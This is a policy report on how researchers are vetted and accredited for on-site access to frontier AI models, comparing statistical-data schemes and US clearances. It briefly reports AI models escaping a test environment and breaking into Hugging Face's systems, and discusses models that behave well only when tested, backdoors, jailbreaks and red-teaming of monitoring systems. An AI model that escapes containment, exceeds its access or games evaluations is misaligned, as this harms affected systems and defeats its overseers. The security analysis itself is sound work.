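# Vetting, clearance and accreditation of researchers for on-site access to frontier AI models

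## What researchers on site can reach, and how they are admitted today

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most developers keep these models closed, so customers send text to a model on the developer's machines and get text back. Outside researchers test the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. Until 2026 they worked almost entirely at a distance, through much the same kind of connection that customers use. Since then a few have begun to work inside the companies, and someone has to decide whom to admit, what to let them touch, how to watch them and what to do if they break the rules. AI developers are only starting to make such decisions, which nuclear plants and bank supervisors have made for decades.

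The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, most need guarding. Training a frontier model to produce them takes enormous computing power. Once someone copies them, nobody can take the copy back. That person can run the model on their own hardware, out of the developer's sight, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Much of the protection is technical. A developer can keep the weights on machines with no connection to outside networks, log every session and make credentials expire. But researchers need permission to use the system, and someone with permission doesn't need to break in. Security specialists call such a person an insider, whether the harm they do is deliberate or accidental. Insiders can also leave with knowledge that no exit scan would detect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the research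 institute GovAI, notes that a visitor may overhear conversations, notice systems outside the agreed scope, or learn how a company's engineers approach a security problem.

The same paper argues that on-site work is safer, on balance, than equally deep remote access. Remote access means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weak, whereas on site the developer can supply the devices, escort the visitor and lock the review room. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. On-site access removes most of that exposure, but the developer then depends more on the researcher's character.

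### Three levels of access

How much a visitor could steal or damage depends on what they can reach. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how much time they get, and groups the combinations into three levels.

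At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and receives little documentation. At AL2, or grey-box access, the evaluator might also see log-probabilities (the scores the model computes for each possible next word) or some of the activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), and the developer explains more about training and safeguards. At AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator has access to the weights, the activations, the gradients (the signals that guide changes to the weights during training) and comprehensive internal documentation. The paper suggests that AL1 might suit a minor update to an existing model, AL2 a release with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a step-change in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the result.

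Even the lower levels of access carry risk, because a skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. The boundaries between levels are also unsettled. Charnock and Tlaie's group count the ability to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on chosen data, as part of white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels but puts fine-tuning at AL2 and reserves full write access for AL3, so two companies could both promise "AL2" and mean different things.

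The distinction between read and write access is more useful for deciding whom to trust. Someone who can read the weights can also copy them unless something prevents it, so read access makes theft possible. Write access allows tampering, because it lets someone change the weights or the safety controls around them. They could remove the model's refusals or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Hurel and her co-authors contrast this with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into ignoring its safety training. A jailbreak's effect ends with the session, but an altered model behaves differently for everyone who uses it afterwards.

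A developer can grant one permission without the other, and can also narrow either. Evaluators can run some white-box analyses through a suitable interface without holding the parameters. The developer can then rely partly on the interface instead of on trust in the evaluator.

### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their paper for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. The paper, published in May 2026, presents a matrix that maps types of access to security risks. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy people from government, civil society and the AI companies. Google supported the project.

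The rating rule is simple. A risk is High where that kind of access is the main mechanism of an attack, so that without it the attack would be much harder. It is Medium where the access meaningfully helps but is not the main mechanism, and Low where the contribution is indirect or limited. Three kinds of access from the matrix show the pattern:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Writing to internals |
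|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation (turning the model to real-world harm) | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
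| Access persistence (access that outlasts its authorisation) | Medium | Not rated | High |

Write access has four High ratings and no Low ones. Hurel and colleagues rank it as the riskiest kind of access because it lets an adversary tamper directly with the model's behaviour. It therefore also rates High for persistence, since a forgotten account with write permission lets its holder keep making changes. Reading internals rates High for both theft and accidental exposure. Hurel and colleagues classify the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model as accidental exposure; its weights appeared on a file-sharing network after Meta had distributed them to approved researchers.

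The paper describes its ratings as indicative and some of the threats as still theoretical. The rating rule also measures only how much a kind of access contributes to an attack, not how bad the outcome would be. A developer that notices tampering can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, but it cannot reverse a theft. A government mainly worried about a rival state obtaining the weights would therefore have good reason to treat read access as the more serious permission, however many High ratings each kind of access has.

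The taskforce's scheme addresses individuals' suitability for access only in its list of controls. It lists security screening of personnel as a control against model theft, and third-party vetting and tiers of access "depending on clearance or scope" as controls against weaponisation. It makes the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for the screening and vetting, but does not say what to look for or what result should keep someone out.

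### Outsiders inside the laboratories in 2026

Charnock and Williams's group use the term "embedded assessment" for work by independent evaluators who have access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of its own employees, usually in its offices. They count METR's placement of one person at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first. According to METR (2026), David Rein spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR says Anthropic gave him "substantial access to relevant internal systems and information" and that Anthropic staff were available to answer questions.

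The next placements followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate what the models had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first, and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data they were given, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

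Around the same time, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot review of its monitoring. The published physical terms for this placement are more detailed than for any other. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary that was made public.

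The chief executives promised much more in September. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Later that month both companies, with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted at the time that there were still no uniform rules for such work. Anthropic named Faculty, a specialist AI company owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, with the details of access still to be settled.

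OpenAI made its first agreements under its pledge with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The terms below come from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators, and from accounts of them in Mother Jones and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

| Evaluator | Who and how long | What they can reach | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses the staff contacts and may withhold material on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property |
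| METR | First phase, on one large training run | Sampling from checkpoints of that run, records of training and testing, monitoring records | Narrower than the survey of misalignment that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, safety documentation | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
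| Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including analysis of model internals | The vaguest terms of the four |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general description of the access, in which assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints and source code. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. Access to one could mean sending it prompts, which is close to AL1, or opening the file, which is AL3, and a security officer would see these as quite different permissions. The announcement specifies sampling for METR. The published wording doesn't specify the kind of access for the others, although Goodfire's work on model internals must involve at least reading activations. Nothing in the announced terms suggests that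 any of the four may write to the weights of a model in use.

Critics said this access fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The critics seem right about the gap, but some of these limits look like a substitute for vetting, since a company with no settled way of deciding whether to trust a visitor will tend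 to restrict the visit.

### What is public about the checks on people

Little has been published about how researchers are vetted for on-site access. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams, but the announced terms do not include the criteria for approval. None of the published accounts of the 2026 placements describes an identity check, a search of criminal records, an interview about foreign ties or a rule on nationality. Some of these measures may well have been in place. Charnock and Williams's group expects that evaluators may need vetting and says that many of the requirements overlap with the routine for new employees, so the measures may have seemed too ordinary to mention.

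The measures that companies have disclosed or discussed are mostly forms of supervision. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, reported that the laboratories feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals, and that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once. Charnock and Williams's group adds cooling-off periods, during which a former evaluator could not join a competitor. The group argues that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less of a risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. That is plausible for trade secrets, but such restrictions do less to stop someone who means to pass the weights to a foreign intelligence service and isn't seeking a job at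 a competitor.

Supervision also gets harder as visits become larger and longer. One employee can accompany one visitor for three weeks fairly easily. Apollo's arrangement covers six people for four months, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments become continuous, with access comparable to that of staff who do similar work. As visitors get closer to continuous, staff-level access, the developer has to rely more on having chosen the right people.

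Public discussion tends to use "vetting" for several different decisions about which researchers to admit. Strictly, vetting is any check of a person's identity, history, ties and conduct, whether by an employer, a university or a state. A security clearance is a government's decision, based on vetting, that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. A company cannot issue one, and its model weights are not classified merely because they are valuable. Accreditation is a formal finding that a researcher, or an organisation that employs researchers, is qualified for the work and bound by its rules. A person can have one of these without another. An officer with a high clearance may know nothing about neural networks, and an accredited laboratory can employ someone with an undisclosed debt to a foreign government.

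Whoever admits a researcher to a frontier model has to settle four questions. The first is whether the person is qualified, meaning that the work is worth the risk and they know how to do it without causing an accident. In 2026 the companies settled this by choosing organisations with a reputation. The second is whether the person can be trusted, given their history, their loyalties and who might have a hold over them. The public record has the least on this question. The third is whether they stay trustworthy. Someone who was trustworthy in the first week may have a job offer from a rival by the fourth month, or a relative under pressure abroad, and a check at admission cannot detect either. The fourth is what happens if they break the rules. OpenAI was able to dismiss three of its own safety researchers in October 2026, but it cannot dismiss METR's. It can only end the visit and rely on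 whatever the contract provides.

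## Accredited-researcher schemes and what they would transfer to AI models

Statistical agencies hold individual tax and census records that economists want to study but the law forbids the agencies to publish. Several governments therefore accredit researchers to work on the records under supervision, and the United Kingdom and the United States have done so for years. In October 2025 the European Union opened a similar scheme for the internal data of large online platforms. It is the closest of the three to the AI case, because the data belongs to private companies that may not want to share it.

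### The UK accredited researcher

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets British public authorities disclose data for research in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, must first accredit the researchers, the project and the organisation that will hold the data.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) handles the researchers' applications. Applicants need either a degree at lower second-class level or above with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or three years' experience of quantitative research. They then take Safe Researcher Training, a free course on data security, personal responsibility and publishing results without exposing anyone's records. After passing the test, they accept a declaration committing them to protect the data, and their names go on a public register. Accreditation lasts five years, and to renew it, researchers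 must prove their qualifications and pass the test again. People who don't yet qualify can get three years' provisional accreditation if a fully accredited colleague in the same organisation supervises all their projects and accepts responsibility for any breach.

Accreditation alone doesn't give access to any data, because each project needs its own approval. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, three members of a panel, at least one of them independent, consider each application by correspondence. Researchers then work inside a trusted research environment, a controlled system where they can analyse data but not take it away. Foreign residents can also apply, but the UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher* (2019) requires them to carry out their projects in a secure environment in the UK.

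Accrediting a researcher takes three to five weeks, according to *Researcher approvals and training*, a guide for Scottish applicants. This is fairly quick, partly because the published steps include no criminal-records check, interview or questions about foreign ties. The public register lists only people the authority accepted, so it can't show how many the authority turned away.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) is now tightening parts of its scheme. Its notice *Replacing the Research Accreditation Service (RAS)* announced a plan to add an identity check, and the draft criteria in its *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, which had a closing date of 23 October 2026, include one. The criteria would also limit access to people physically in the UK and require the organisations holding the data to look for users who disguise their location. The authority could withdraw accreditation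 from anyone who lied on the form, committed a relevant offence or carelessly let an unaccredited person see identifiable data, and the researcher could appeal. However, the draft would reduce the experience requirement from three years to two.

### Special Sworn Status in the United States

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure rooms, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks, where outside researchers can work on confidential government data. To let researchers use its own data, the Census Bureau gives them Special Sworn Status, a legal position close to that of its staff. The centers' *Researcher Handbook* (2026) states that nobody has a right to this status and that the Bureau grants it to further its own work.

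The U.S. Census Bureau reviews the project first. Its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes a review of up to twelve weeks, with at least two subject experts and separate checks on policy, disclosure risk and whether the data exist. Applicants must show that public data could not answer their question and that the project would bring the Bureau at least one of thirteen listed benefits. The Bureau does not accept projects with a commercial or law-enforcement purpose.

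After the project review, applicants go through three phases of vetting. They first submit fingerprints and a notarised document and complete online training. They then fill in an online background check on where they have lived, studied, worked and travelled, and provide references. The last phase is an interview. The Bureau makes the initial review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a Pentagon agency that runs background investigations for much of the federal government, makes the final one. The Bureau advises allowing at least three to four months for vetting, and longer for foreign nationals. With the project review included, researchers can wait six months or more between submitting a proposal and seeing any data.

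Researchers must also have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months, and must belong to a US institution. The residence rule applies to citizens and foreign nationals alike, so an American who has just spent three years in London fails it. The Bureau doesn't give its reasons on the page, but residence leaves a record that American investigators can check, which a foreign passport doesn't.

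Successful applicants swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality, and the penalties for breaking it include prison. They must renew their status and their data security training every year, and report any change of address, employer, citizenship or visa. They may not work on the project from abroad, and anyone who works outside the country for three months or more loses the status until they return and qualify again.

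Much of the protection comes from the room where researchers work. They sit at terminals without hard drives, connected to Census Bureau servers elsewhere, and the laboratory stores no census or tax files. The network has no route to the internet. Laptops and USB sticks are banned, and researchers may not let anyone else in, even a colleague who forgot a badge. They may keep a phone to play music they downloaded beforehand. Nothing derived from the data may leave without review, not even handwritten notes or remarks about the general pattern of the results. The Bureau tells researchers to allow six weeks for a review, or less if they ask to release only the direction and statistical significance of their estimates. Some experienced researchers can later work remotely, on less restricted data.

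Public figures on the scheme cover projects, not people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Newly Available Information on FSRDC Projects Using Census Bureau Data*, a notice last revised in April 2025, gives a total of more than 600 current and completed projects.

### The EU's vetted researcher

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those that have more than 45 million monthly users in the Union. Under Article 40, researchers can access these larger companies' non-public data to study "systemic risks" such as damage to elections or the spread of illegal content. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the researchers.

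Ireland's coordinator, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, matters most, because so many platforms have their European base there. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

1. belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research;
2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who funds the research;
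4. show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that they need this data, for this length of time;
6. study systemic risks or the measures taken against them;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Declaring a commercial interest isn't enough to satisfy the second condition. The applicant has to be free of it.

Researchers can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator where the platform is established decides. A delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025, gives that coordinator 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the dates and the method of access. The platform might send the data by secure file transfer, or the data might stay in a controlled environment that the platform or a third party runs.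 The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Approval covers one project on one platform. Adding a colleague to the team requires a new application, and researchers can't show the data to peer reviewers. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the coordinator can also end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

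The scheme has started slowly. Before it opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator that they expected to make 602 applications in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) counted 49 applications across the Union by 19 May, almost seven months after the scheme opened. No application had succeeded by mid-September, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026).

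*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the refusals in some detail. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it fell short on five of the seven conditions. The team worked full time at two Dutch universities but failed to prove their status because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Their data security plans followed what had worked in grant applications, but the regulator wanted more. They concluded that Article 40, though it looks like a researcher's own application, is a legal procedure that a university has to prepare with its lawyers and security officers. They accept most of the blame. If a team that had already taken part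 in a pilot of the procedure could fail this badly, small institutions will find it harder.

For data that is already public, the Act has researchers apply to the platform itself instead. Bruns reports from another talk that X rejects about three quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three quarters. Their pools of applicants may differ, but both companies were applying the same law, and so wide a gap suggests that the outcome depends a good deal on who does the vetting. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms in which no applicant got direct access from X, and many faced rounds of follow-up questions that never ended. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's promise to rebuild its vetting.

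### The Five Safes, applied to a model's activations

Behind the British scheme is a framework called the Five Safes, which the ONS developed in the early 2000s and which Safe Researcher Training covers. It divides a decision about access into five questions:

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data?
- Safe people: will these researchers use it properly?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work prevent misuse?
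- Safe data: how much harm could the data do if it got out?
- Safe outputs: do the published results give anything away?

Access does not require a perfect score on all five. An agency can give almost anyone a harmless dataset, and can let researchers see very sensitive records if the room is secure enough. The framework is therefore mostly a way to decide which controls to rely on.

Suppose a university researcher works on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. She wants to know whether a frontier model registers internally that it is being tested, because such a model might behave well only during tests. She needs to see the model's activations, so her request is at AL2.

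Reviewers of the project would ask why the researcher needs this model. The Census Bureau's test of need applies well here. If a model whose weights anyone can download would answer her question, she should use that one. She can argue for access if the effect she is studying appears only in the most capable systems.

As evidence that she is a "safe" person, the researcher can show a doctorate, publications and an employer that vouches for her. She could also take a course on the site's rules and sign a declaration. The British scheme would require nothing more, while the American one would also require a review of her travel history and an in-person interview.

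The physical setup of the Census Bureau's laboratories could be copied almost unchanged for a research enclave, a secured site where researchers study a model that may not leave it. Researchers would use terminals without storage, the model would run on machines elsewhere, and the network would be closed to the outside.

Safe data is harder to transfer to AI models. Statistical agencies remove names and addresses before researchers see a file, and the file stays useful. A developer can't remove the dangerous part of a model's weights in the same way and leave a model worth studying, but it can limit what a researcher sees. An interface could run her prompts through the model and return activations from a few layers (the successive stages of the computation) without showing her the weights.

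Her raw results would still be enormous. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, so that the file is one terabyte, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or fragment of a word). The activations from a single layer over 50 million tokens would also come to one terabyte. These are round, invented figures, but they show that a security system that monitors only how much data leaves could not distinguish ordinary research from theft. The activations would have to stay inside, as census records do, and only her findings would go out.

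A researcher's findings might be a few charts, some error rates and a description of the method, all short enough for a person to read. A reviewer could check them much as a disclosure officer checks a table of regression coefficients. Results that are dangerous in themselves would be harder to review. If a researcher found a pattern of activations that switches off the model's refusals, the paper would help anyone who later stole the weights, even though it contained none of them. Census reviewers look for information about individual people and firms, which they can define precisely, whereas reviewers of AI research would have to judge what others might do with a finding.

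### Where the comparison breaks down

Output review covers only what a researcher submits, so protection against theft, whether of tax returns or model weights, has to come from the room and the choice of people. Strict control of networks and storage devices should do more for weights than it does for statistics, because a researcher can memorise a company's sales figure but not a terabyte of weights, and a fragment of the weights is far less useful than the whole. But a researcher who does copy the model file has the entire model, while one who copies a table from a statistical laboratory has only that table. A researcher can also memorise some of a developer's secrets, such as how it trained the model.

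Statistical schemes also offer little guidance on write access. A census researcher who spoils a working file harms nobody outside the project, whereas a backdoor in a model in use affects everyone who uses it. The feature worth borrowing from these schemes is the separate workspace. Researchers who need to modify the model should get their own copy inside the enclave, and the developer should destroy that copy afterwards and never release anything built on it.

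The bigger gap is that British accreditation and the EU's seven conditions screen for competence and a legitimate purpose, but not for hidden motives. A well-qualified researcher with a good project, sound funding and a secret arrangement with a foreign intelligence service would pass both. The EU test of independence would catch someone on a rival's payroll, and would also be a problem for any AI evaluator that earns fees from the developer it evaluates, but it wasn't designed to catch spies. Screening this way is reasonable for most statistical data, since few states would place an economist in a laboratory to read business surveys. Frontier weights are a much more attractive target, so even a spotless record in the statistical schemes would be little evidence that the same checks would work at an AI company. Special Sworn Status comes closer because it includes a background investigation,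 though its purpose is still to protect the people who supplied the data.

Vetting can also take too long. Under the American timetable, METR's researcher would have waited half a year to start his three weeks at Anthropic, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. The British arrangement handles this best because it separates the person from the project. A researcher goes through accreditation once every five years, and each new project then needs only its own approval. An AI scheme built this way could finish the slow background check early and quickly decide the scope of access when a model is ready. The EU scheme would be a poor one to copy here because it decides on the person and project together and starts again for each platform.

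The EU scheme has a different strength: the company doesn't choose its own examiners, whereas OpenAI does. Article 40 lets a platform object only on stated grounds, and a regulator rules on the objection. If AI law copied this rule, though, a developer could object on security grounds to every request for white-box access. The regulator would have to judge for itself whether an enclave was secure enough, and few regulators have staff who could.

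Article 40 already applies to ChatGPT, which Bruns notes the EU has designated as a very large search engine. Under the Irish regulator's guidance, vetted researchers may request any type of data that meets the conditions, so they might be able to ask OpenAI for records of how people use ChatGPT. A request for activations would be hard to justify, and a request for weights would be even harder.

### What exists for AI evaluators

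There is no equivalent of the British register for people who study frontier models on site. Hurel and colleagues list a growing field of private evaluators and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But there is no common licence that developers could use to judge which of them are safe to let in. There are four partial arrangements, each built for a somewhat different purpose.

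OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is a scheme for customers. The company's models refuse some requests that could help an attacker, which also hinders professional network defenders. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams, to get fewer refusals on security work. Participants still only send prompts and read answers. The scheme shows that a developer can check large numbers of people quickly when their access is limited, but an identity check wouldn't be enough for someone working on site near the model weights.

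The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, comes nearer to accreditation. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test their riskiest models. The evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience of testing models, have proper information security, and agree to protect confidential business information. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches in good time and finds nobody suitable. No public body certifies the evaluators, so the developer decides who is adequate, and the exception for a failed search gives it a reason to set its standard high. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it much harder for a developer to claim that it could find nobody suitable.

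Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The experts must meet the criteria for the Act's scientific panel, which are expertise in AI, independence from any provider, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. A public authority assesses named people against these criteria. Like the seven conditions for platform data, the criteria cover competence and conflicts of interest but not background checks.

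California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol in a register run by a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them. A developer could use the register to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about them. Enrolment is weaker than accreditation, which would require someone to test what the auditor can do.

| Arrangement | What it approves | Who decides | What the checks cover |
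|---|---|---|---|
| UK accredited researcher | Persons, projects and the organisations that hold the data, each separately | UK Statistics Authority | Competence, training, public benefit |
| Special Sworn Status | Persons, after approval of a project | Census Bureau, with a defence agency investigating | Background, residence, need for the data |
| EU vetted researcher | Named persons for one project, through their institution | Regulator where the platform is based | Affiliation, independence, data security |
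| Trusted Access for Cyber | Persons and company teams | OpenAI | Identity, legitimate use |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators, usually organisations | The developer | Expertise, security, confidentiality |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Persons | European Commission | Expertise, independence |
| California's Assembly Bill 1405 | Auditors, whether persons or firms | State agency keeps the register | Enrolment |

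The distinction between people and organisations matters more for AI than it has for statistics. A university has lawyers, a security office and a reputation to lose, and the EU scheme relies on all of them. Many AI evaluators are small nonprofits founded in the past few years. The best precedent for them may be the British scheme's accreditation of data processors. Under the draft criteria, these organisations must show that they are "fit and proper", submit to audits and disclose past security incidents, including those that led to no penalty. Both evaluators and enclave operators could hold that kind of accreditation. It would not establish whether each person the organisation sends can be trusted. Of the seven arrangements, only Special Sworn Status brings in a government security agency to check this.

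## National security clearances: who gets one and how

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which makes the final check on the Census Bureau's researchers, also makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, by its own count (DCSA, 2025). Clearance investigators look for problems that most accreditation schemes ignore, such as debts, hidden foreign ties and a history of lying, so some security specialists want similar checks for people who work with frontier models. But the clearance system exists to protect the government's own secrets, and most outside AI researchers have no way to get a clearance.

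### One applicant, step by step

Suppose an American company that tests AI systems for the Pentagon hires a machine-learning researcher. She was born in Turkey, came to the United States for her doctorate and later became a citizen. She still has a Turkish passport, her parents live in Ankara, and her brother works for a Turkish ministry. Her job requires a Top Secret clearance, the level above Secret.

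A researcher can't apply for an American security clearance on her own initiative. The criteria are in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, a directive known as SEAD 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent and which took effect in June 2017. SEAD 4 covers people who work or want to work for the executive branch or on its behalf, and people whose work for certain other bodies requires access to classified information. She therefore needs a sponsor with work for her that requires the clearance. Her employer needs a facility clearance, and officials also check whether foreign owners have influence over the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency aims to finish that vetting within 14 days in 90% of cases.

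Next, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire. The government has used the same three forms for more than thirty years, and in April 2026 DCSA began testing a single, simpler replacement. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that about 3% of cases are returned at this stage because of missing fingerprints, incomplete paperwork or similar problems. Each returned case takes 12.5 days on average to correct.

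*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda from the think tank RAND, the security company Irregular and others, describes what investigators look at, including an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media. Applicants give fingerprints and may have to take a polygraph test. Under SEAD 4, the US guidelines for deciding clearances, officials may not hold counselling in itself against an applicant, or refuse a clearance solely because an examiner read the polygraph chart unfavourably. Deliberately leaving something off the form, however, is itself a ground for refusal, so an applicant would take a much greater risk by hiding a relative than by listing one.

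A researcher may be able to start work before the full investigation ends if the agency makes a preliminary determination, based on a form that raises no concerns, fingerprints and the few record checks that tend to reveal the most. For high-risk posts, the category that includes Top Secret, this took an average of 24 days in the spring of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people start their jobs this way, though only about half the agencies supplied data.

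When the investigators finish, adjudicators decide whether the applicant is an acceptable risk, using 13 guidelines: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The guidelines list facts that count against an applicant and others that can excuse them. Unpaid debts count against her, but much less if she lost her job and then dealt with her creditors responsibly. Unexplained wealth also counts against her.

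Adjudicators then consider the "whole person", including how serious and recent any misconduct was, the applicant's age at the time, her motive, whether she is likely to do it again and whether anyone could use it to pressure her. They can approve her outright, with a warning, or as an exception if particular safeguards would manage a particular risk. If doubt remains, they must resolve it in favour of national security and deny her clearance.

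SEAD 4 differs from the Five Safes, under which a secure room can compensate for knowing little about the researcher. SEAD 4 presumes that "no amount of oversight or security procedures" can replace a person's integrity, and it allows safeguards to make up for a weakness only as an exception.

A favourable decision makes a researcher eligible for access, but she then gets access only to what her work requires, a principle called need-to-know. The Defense Department counts eligible people who have access separately from those who don't. For AI research, need-to-know would matter as much as the clearance. Someone who studies how a model refuses requests doesn't need the file that contains its weights, even if she is cleared to the highest level.

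The government keeps checking people after they are cleared. It used to reinvestigate them at intervals, but at the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The government now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search records for new problems, such as an arrest, and alert a security officer.

### Foreign relatives and foreign passports

Guideline B, foreign influence, concerns people and property abroad that someone could use to put pressure on an applicant. Foreign contact counts against an applicant when it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion, so having relatives abroad isn't disqualifying in itself. Adjudicators also consider which country is involved, including whether it is known to target Americans to obtain secrets.

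The Turkish-born researcher's main problem is her brother. He works for a foreign government, which could threaten his job or have him ask her for a favour. She can't argue that her contact with foreigners is casual and infrequent, because he is family. She could argue that his work is so remote from intelligence that she is unlikely ever to have to choose between his interests and those of the United States, or that her ties to America are so deep that she would put American interests first anyway. An American husband, a house and fifteen years of working in the country would support the second argument. The first would be much easier to make if her brother taught in a village school.

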